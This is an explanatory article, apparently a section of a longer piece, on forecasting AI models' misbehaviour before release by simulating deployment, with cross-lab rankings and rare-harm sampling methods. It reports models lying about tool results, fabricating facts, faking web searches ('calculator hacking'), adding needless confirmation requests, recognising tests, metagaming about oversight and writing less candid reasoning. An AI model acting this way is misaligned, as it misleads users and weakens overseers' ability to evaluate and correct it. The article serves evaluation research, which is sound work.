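2. The new model writes the next answer.
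3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the team's list.
4. The team adds any new kinds to the list and fixes the instructions for a judge model, which checks every answer against every category. The share of answers it flags in a category is the forecast.
5. After release, the same judge model checks real conversations with the new model, and the team compares the actual rates with the forecast.

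The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5 Thinking judged each answer against fixed descriptions of 20 categories, such as hateful content or lying about tools, rather than picking the better of two answers. The team reported failures per 100,000 turns, where a turn is one answer from the model.

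The sample of ChatGPT conversations excludes business customers, users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. It also includes only one new answer per conversation, so it doesn't show how a user would have reacted to that answer. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

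At the failure rates seen in real use, a small pairwise test could reveal little about harm. The 11 categories of disallowed content add up to about 312 failures per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4 and 242 for GPT-5.2. If raters compared these two models and voted only on such content, at least 99.4% of their votes would be ties. In a test with 252 prompts, each model would fail less than once on average.

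Deception was more common. Its seven categories, which include invented tool results and false claims to have finished a task, add up to about 1,113 failures per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4. One category, fabricated facts, comes close to measuring honesty in the strict sense, because it covers answers that present something as true when the model's written reasoning indicates it is not. But this check works only as long as models write down their reasoning candidly, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

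### Forecasts and actual rates

The main test was GPT-5.4. The team registered its forecasts before the release and revised them afterwards, when it had made the simulation more realistic, but before anyone on the team had looked at the actual rates. These are five of the 20 categories, in failures per 100,000 turns:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
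| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first three forecasts were good, and the one for lying about tools would have been a valuable warning. The last, for calculator hacking, was badly wrong. In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this would become rarer, but it tripled, to 21 times the forecast rate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the releases.

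Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. Across nine categories of disallowed content and three model changes, actual rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them (92%), compared with seven (54%) for Challenging Prompts.

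That gap is less reliable than it appears. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concern extremist content, where every model had a failure rate of 0%, so the comparison ended in a tie, which the team counted as a wrong prediction. The simulation was right and Challenging Prompts wrong in only five of the 13 cases. The reverse never happened, but the difference is not statistically significant.

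Even so, those three ties are a good reason to use representative samples. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the actual rate of extremist content rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 turns. Results on the difficult prompts were already at their ceiling and showed no change, while the simulation, which used ordinary conversations, predicted a rise.

The method did less well against simply forecasting, without simulation, that the new model will misbehave at the same rate as the old one. The team scored each forecast by how improbable it made the actual result. If the forecast rate is p and the judge model flags K of N answers, the score is −(K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)), and lower is better. The simulation scored better than the no-change forecast in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average, with a p-value of 0.66.

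A few common behaviours dominate that average. Excluding fabricated facts would have put the simulation ahead, while excluding lying about tools would have put it much further behind. The registered forecasts also mistakenly gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. This error made the no-change forecast look worse than it was, and the team corrected it after seeing the results.

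The simulation had a smaller error than the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories where GPT-5.4's rate differed from GPT-5.2's by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers care most about these large changes, which a no-change forecast cannot predict. But nobody knows before the release which categories will change this much, so developers cannot rely on the simulation only in those categories.

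To find the source of the errors, the team had GPT-5.4 regenerate answers in its own conversations. A perfect simulation would have matched the actual rates, but most of the largest errors remained. This suggests those errors came from differences between the simulated and real software, not from a change in what users asked for. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the software it used to generate the answers, and has since changed that software.

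The misbehaviour rate also depends on what users ask for. In the typical category, a single model's rate varied more between weeks than rates differed between models, although updates to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues now think they should have sampled only the most recent conversations.

Checking forecasts against actual rates cannot reveal every error, because the same judge model produces both figures. If the judge consistently misclassified some harmless kind of answer as hate speech, the forecast could match the actual rate and both would be wrong. At rates of a few failures per 100,000 turns, false alarms could easily outnumber real failures, so people still need to read a sample of the flagged answers.

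The automated audit of simulated conversations has found one fault that nobody was looking for, calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. The audit would have caught it before the release. In 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, the audit found no new kind of misbehaviour. The team therefore concludes that no new kind occurs more than about three times per 100,000 turns, assuming that the audit detects anything that appears at least ten times. There is little evidence for this assumption, since calculator hacking is the only new fault the audit has been shown to catch.

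### Simulating tools

Regenerating an answer is harder when the model acts as an agent that edits files or sends messages, because an unreleased model could do real damage on live systems. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. The second model had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only network services.

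GPT-5.4 then tried to tell real continuations from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated one for the real one in 11.6% of pairs when the simulator had none of these aids, and in 49.5% when the simulator had all of them, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

OpenAI now uses the method for new models. It reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. In December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) listed deployment simulation alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

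### Models that recognise tests

Real conversations have another advantage, which is that they do not look like tests. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, and OpenAI reports that this has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. Williams and colleagues measured recognition in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how others oversee or score it. These are the shares of conversations:

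| Source | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests of scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests of reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

On all three measures, simulated conversations resemble real use far more than the tests of scheming or reward hacking do. Scheming means pursuing a hidden aim, and reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored.

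The copy of GPT-5.2 relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. In real use, its false alarms came largely from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. A reply under the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* adds that failed tools and unexpectedly edited files can make a model mention a test in its reasoning, in both real and simulated conversations.

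The 26.80% for scheming tests largely reflects a single test, in which the model could sabotage a safety evaluation. That test supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 conversations, and 43.68% of those mentioned being tested, but a scenario about a safety evaluation naturally invites talk of evaluations. In eight of the other 14 scheming tests, the reasoning never mentioned being tested. GPT-5.2 could still identify nearly every conversation as a test when asked, so a model may notice that it is being tested without mentioning it in its reasoning.

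Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, tested six models on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six did worse in evaluations than in comparable situations in real use, although people usually worry that models behave better when they think someone is testing them. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured shifted results substantially, in one direction when the stated objective was correct and in the other when it was false.

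This suggests that a model's guess about the purpose of a test matters more than whether it recognises the test. Two models could therefore tie on a test and differ in real use, or the reverse, because they guess differently. Recognition also makes good results harder to interpret. The testing organisation Apollo Research, quoted in the AI publication Transformer, wrote that GPT-6 Astra recognised its tests so often that the model's low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment either way.

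### A public version with fifteen models

Only developers have recent conversations from their own products. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether outsiders could instead use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their chats.

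The two OpenAI researchers had five of the company's models write new final answers to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the failure rates with those in real use. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues reported that the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. Individual forecasts could be much further off. In Sheahan and Carroll's larger comparison, 95% were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. Forecasts from WildChat were especially inaccurate for six categories connected with tools and long tasks, which are rare in chats from 2023.

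Choosing between models is a different task from estimating rates. Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two GPT-5-series models would do better in a category, and they were right 63.9% of the time. That is better than chance, but not by enough to settle a close comparison.

To compare companies, Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four laboratories. GPT-5.4 Thinking judged separately whether each answer contained anything misaligned. It had no list of categories, because the laboratories set different limits on permissible content. The ranking was based on the share of flagged answers.

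The researchers compared this ranking with results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that audits models in invented conversations. Petri was built to provoke serious misbehaviour, such as deception or resistance to oversight, over many turns. By contrast, about two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Yet for the 11 models in both sets, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.973 and put 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order.

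Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement but do not know which is right. Ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency towards safe behaviour that also governs how models act in serious situations, in which case everyday prompts are much more informative than the ties of 2023 suggest. Alternatively, Petri's overall scores may largely reflect ordinary faults, such as made-up facts, poorly judged refusals and a failure to follow instructions. Both tests would then be measuring general quality, and their agreement would reveal little about serious misbehaviour.

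Release dates could also explain much of the agreement. Scores on both tests showed a similar trend across release dates, and if newer models do better on almost any safety test, two tests will rank old and new models similarly even if they measure quite different things. Comparing models released at about the same time would be a more convincing check. Some matches between the two sets are also uncertain, because the researchers had to infer the names of unlabelled models in the Petri chart from their release dates.

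Sheahan and Carroll also worry that an OpenAI judge could be biased towards OpenAI's models. The judge did not know which model had written each answer, but OpenAI's models share policies and safety training, so it may have favoured answers that followed OpenAI's rules. When they repeated the ranking with o3 as the judge, only five of 105 pairs changed places. The result therefore does not depend on one judge model, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could have the same preferences. The agreement with Petri is better evidence against a large bias, at least for the 11 shared models. An obvious next check would be to use a judge from another company.

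### Harms too rare to appear

Even a very large random sample can miss the rarest failures. OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million answers has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. If a service gave a billion answers a day, that failure would happen about 100 times.

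Comparing two models takes more data. With 200,000 answers from each model, a test has 80% power to detect a halving of the failure rate only if the higher rate is at least about 23 per 100,000 turns. Only four of the 11 categories of disallowed content were that common in GPT-5.4's answers.

Evaluators can get more from the same number of answers by stratified sampling. They divide real prompts into groups, sample the risky groups more heavily, and then weight the results by how common each group is in real use. With two groups, the overall harm rate is:

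overall rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂

Here w₁ and w₂ are the groups' shares of real use, and r₁ and r₂ are the harm rates within them. Suppose that 1% of requests concern medicine doses or a personal crisis, that a model gives harmful answers to 5% of these, and that it never does harm otherwise. Its true harm rate is 0.01 × 5% = 0.05%. With 10,000 prompts, the two ways of sampling would typically give these results:

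| | Random sample | Oversampling |
|---|---|---|
| Risky prompts | 100 | 5,000 |
| Other prompts | 9,900 | 5,000 |
| Harmful answers | 5 | 250 |
| Harm rate before weighting | 0.05% | 2.5% |
| Harm rate after weighting | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Before weighting, the oversampled result is 50 times too high. Weighting corrects this. The part of the estimate that comes from risky prompts is also far more precise, with a 95% interval of 0.044% to 0.056%, compared with 0.016% to 0.117% for a random sample containing five harmful answers.

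If none of the answers to the 5,000 other prompts are harmful, the harm rate in that group, which makes up 99% of use, could still be up to 0.06%. The overall rate could therefore be as high as about 0.115%, almost the same upper limit as before. Oversampling gives a precise estimate of the harm that evaluators expected, but does little to rule out harm elsewhere, for example from a model with emergent misalignment. Evaluators still need a large sample of ordinary prompts to rule that out.

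Even if a risky request ends up in the larger group, the estimate remains correct on average, as long as evaluators sample at random within each group and know the groups' sizes. The estimate does become less precise, because a harmful answer in the larger group counts 99 times as much as one in the smaller group. Williams and colleagues did not use stratified sampling, but they suggest it for future versions of their method.

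### Rare answers to a single prompt

Chance also affects how a model answers the same prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. First they collected one answer to each request, with the model always choosing the most probable next word. Then they let the model vary its choices and collected 10,000 answers per request. The table gives the share of requests with at least one harmful answer:

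| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B had the same failure rate with one answer per request, but their rates differed by ten percentage points with 10,000. Some of these failures may be the judge model's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 on average, those errors alone would cause 63% of requests to be marked as having a harmful answer. Olmo-3-7B's much lower rate suggests that the judge was usually more accurate than that.

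Collecting 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They made an unsafe version of each model by steering it, which means adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity while it writes. The unsafe version gives harmful answers far more often, and the researchers correct for this by weighting each answer. For k answers x₁ to x_k to a request c, the estimated probability of harm is:

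Q(c) = (1/k) Σ [p(xᵢ | c)/q(xᵢ | c)] h(xᵢ)

Here p is the probability that the original model would give the answer, q is the probability that the unsafe version would, and h is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. Suppose the unsafe version gives 50 harmful answers out of 500, and each was 1,000 times less likely from the original model. The estimate is 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would take about 10,000 answers, on average, to produce one harmful answer.

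The unsafe version must stay similar to the original. If it mostly gives harmful answers that the original would almost never give, nearly all the weights are close to zero and a few answers drawn by chance determine the estimate. Angell and colleagues kept the two similar by blending their word probabilities, or by having the unsafe version write only the beginning of an answer. They chose the settings automatically using a tenth of the requests. The resulting estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

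Because each estimate takes little compute, the team could also test how much the wording of a request matters. Grok-3 wrote 25 harmless-looking rewordings of each request, without trying to trick the model. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst rewording. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how a model will respond when users phrase the same request differently.

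Estimates for many requests are more useful. If a share F of requests have a risk below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. When 99.99% of requests are below the threshold, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 10,000 new requests will be above it. The team estimated the risks of 30% of its reworded requests and used them to predict the worst cases among the other 70% quite accurately. But both groups contained rewordings of harmful requests, so this does not show that the predictions would hold for ordinary conversations.

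The experiments covered single answers from small models that do not reason before answering. On safe requests, the team estimated only sycophancy and made-up facts, with 20 leading questions for each. For most ordinary prompts, failures were too rare to check the method against ordinary sampling. Angell and colleagues would like to extend it to a realistic mix of safe prompts. Evaluators could then combine it with stratified sampling to estimate harms that are rare both across prompts and among the answers to each prompt. At present, only the developer of a commercial model could do this, because steering requires access to the model's internals and the weighting requires data on real use.
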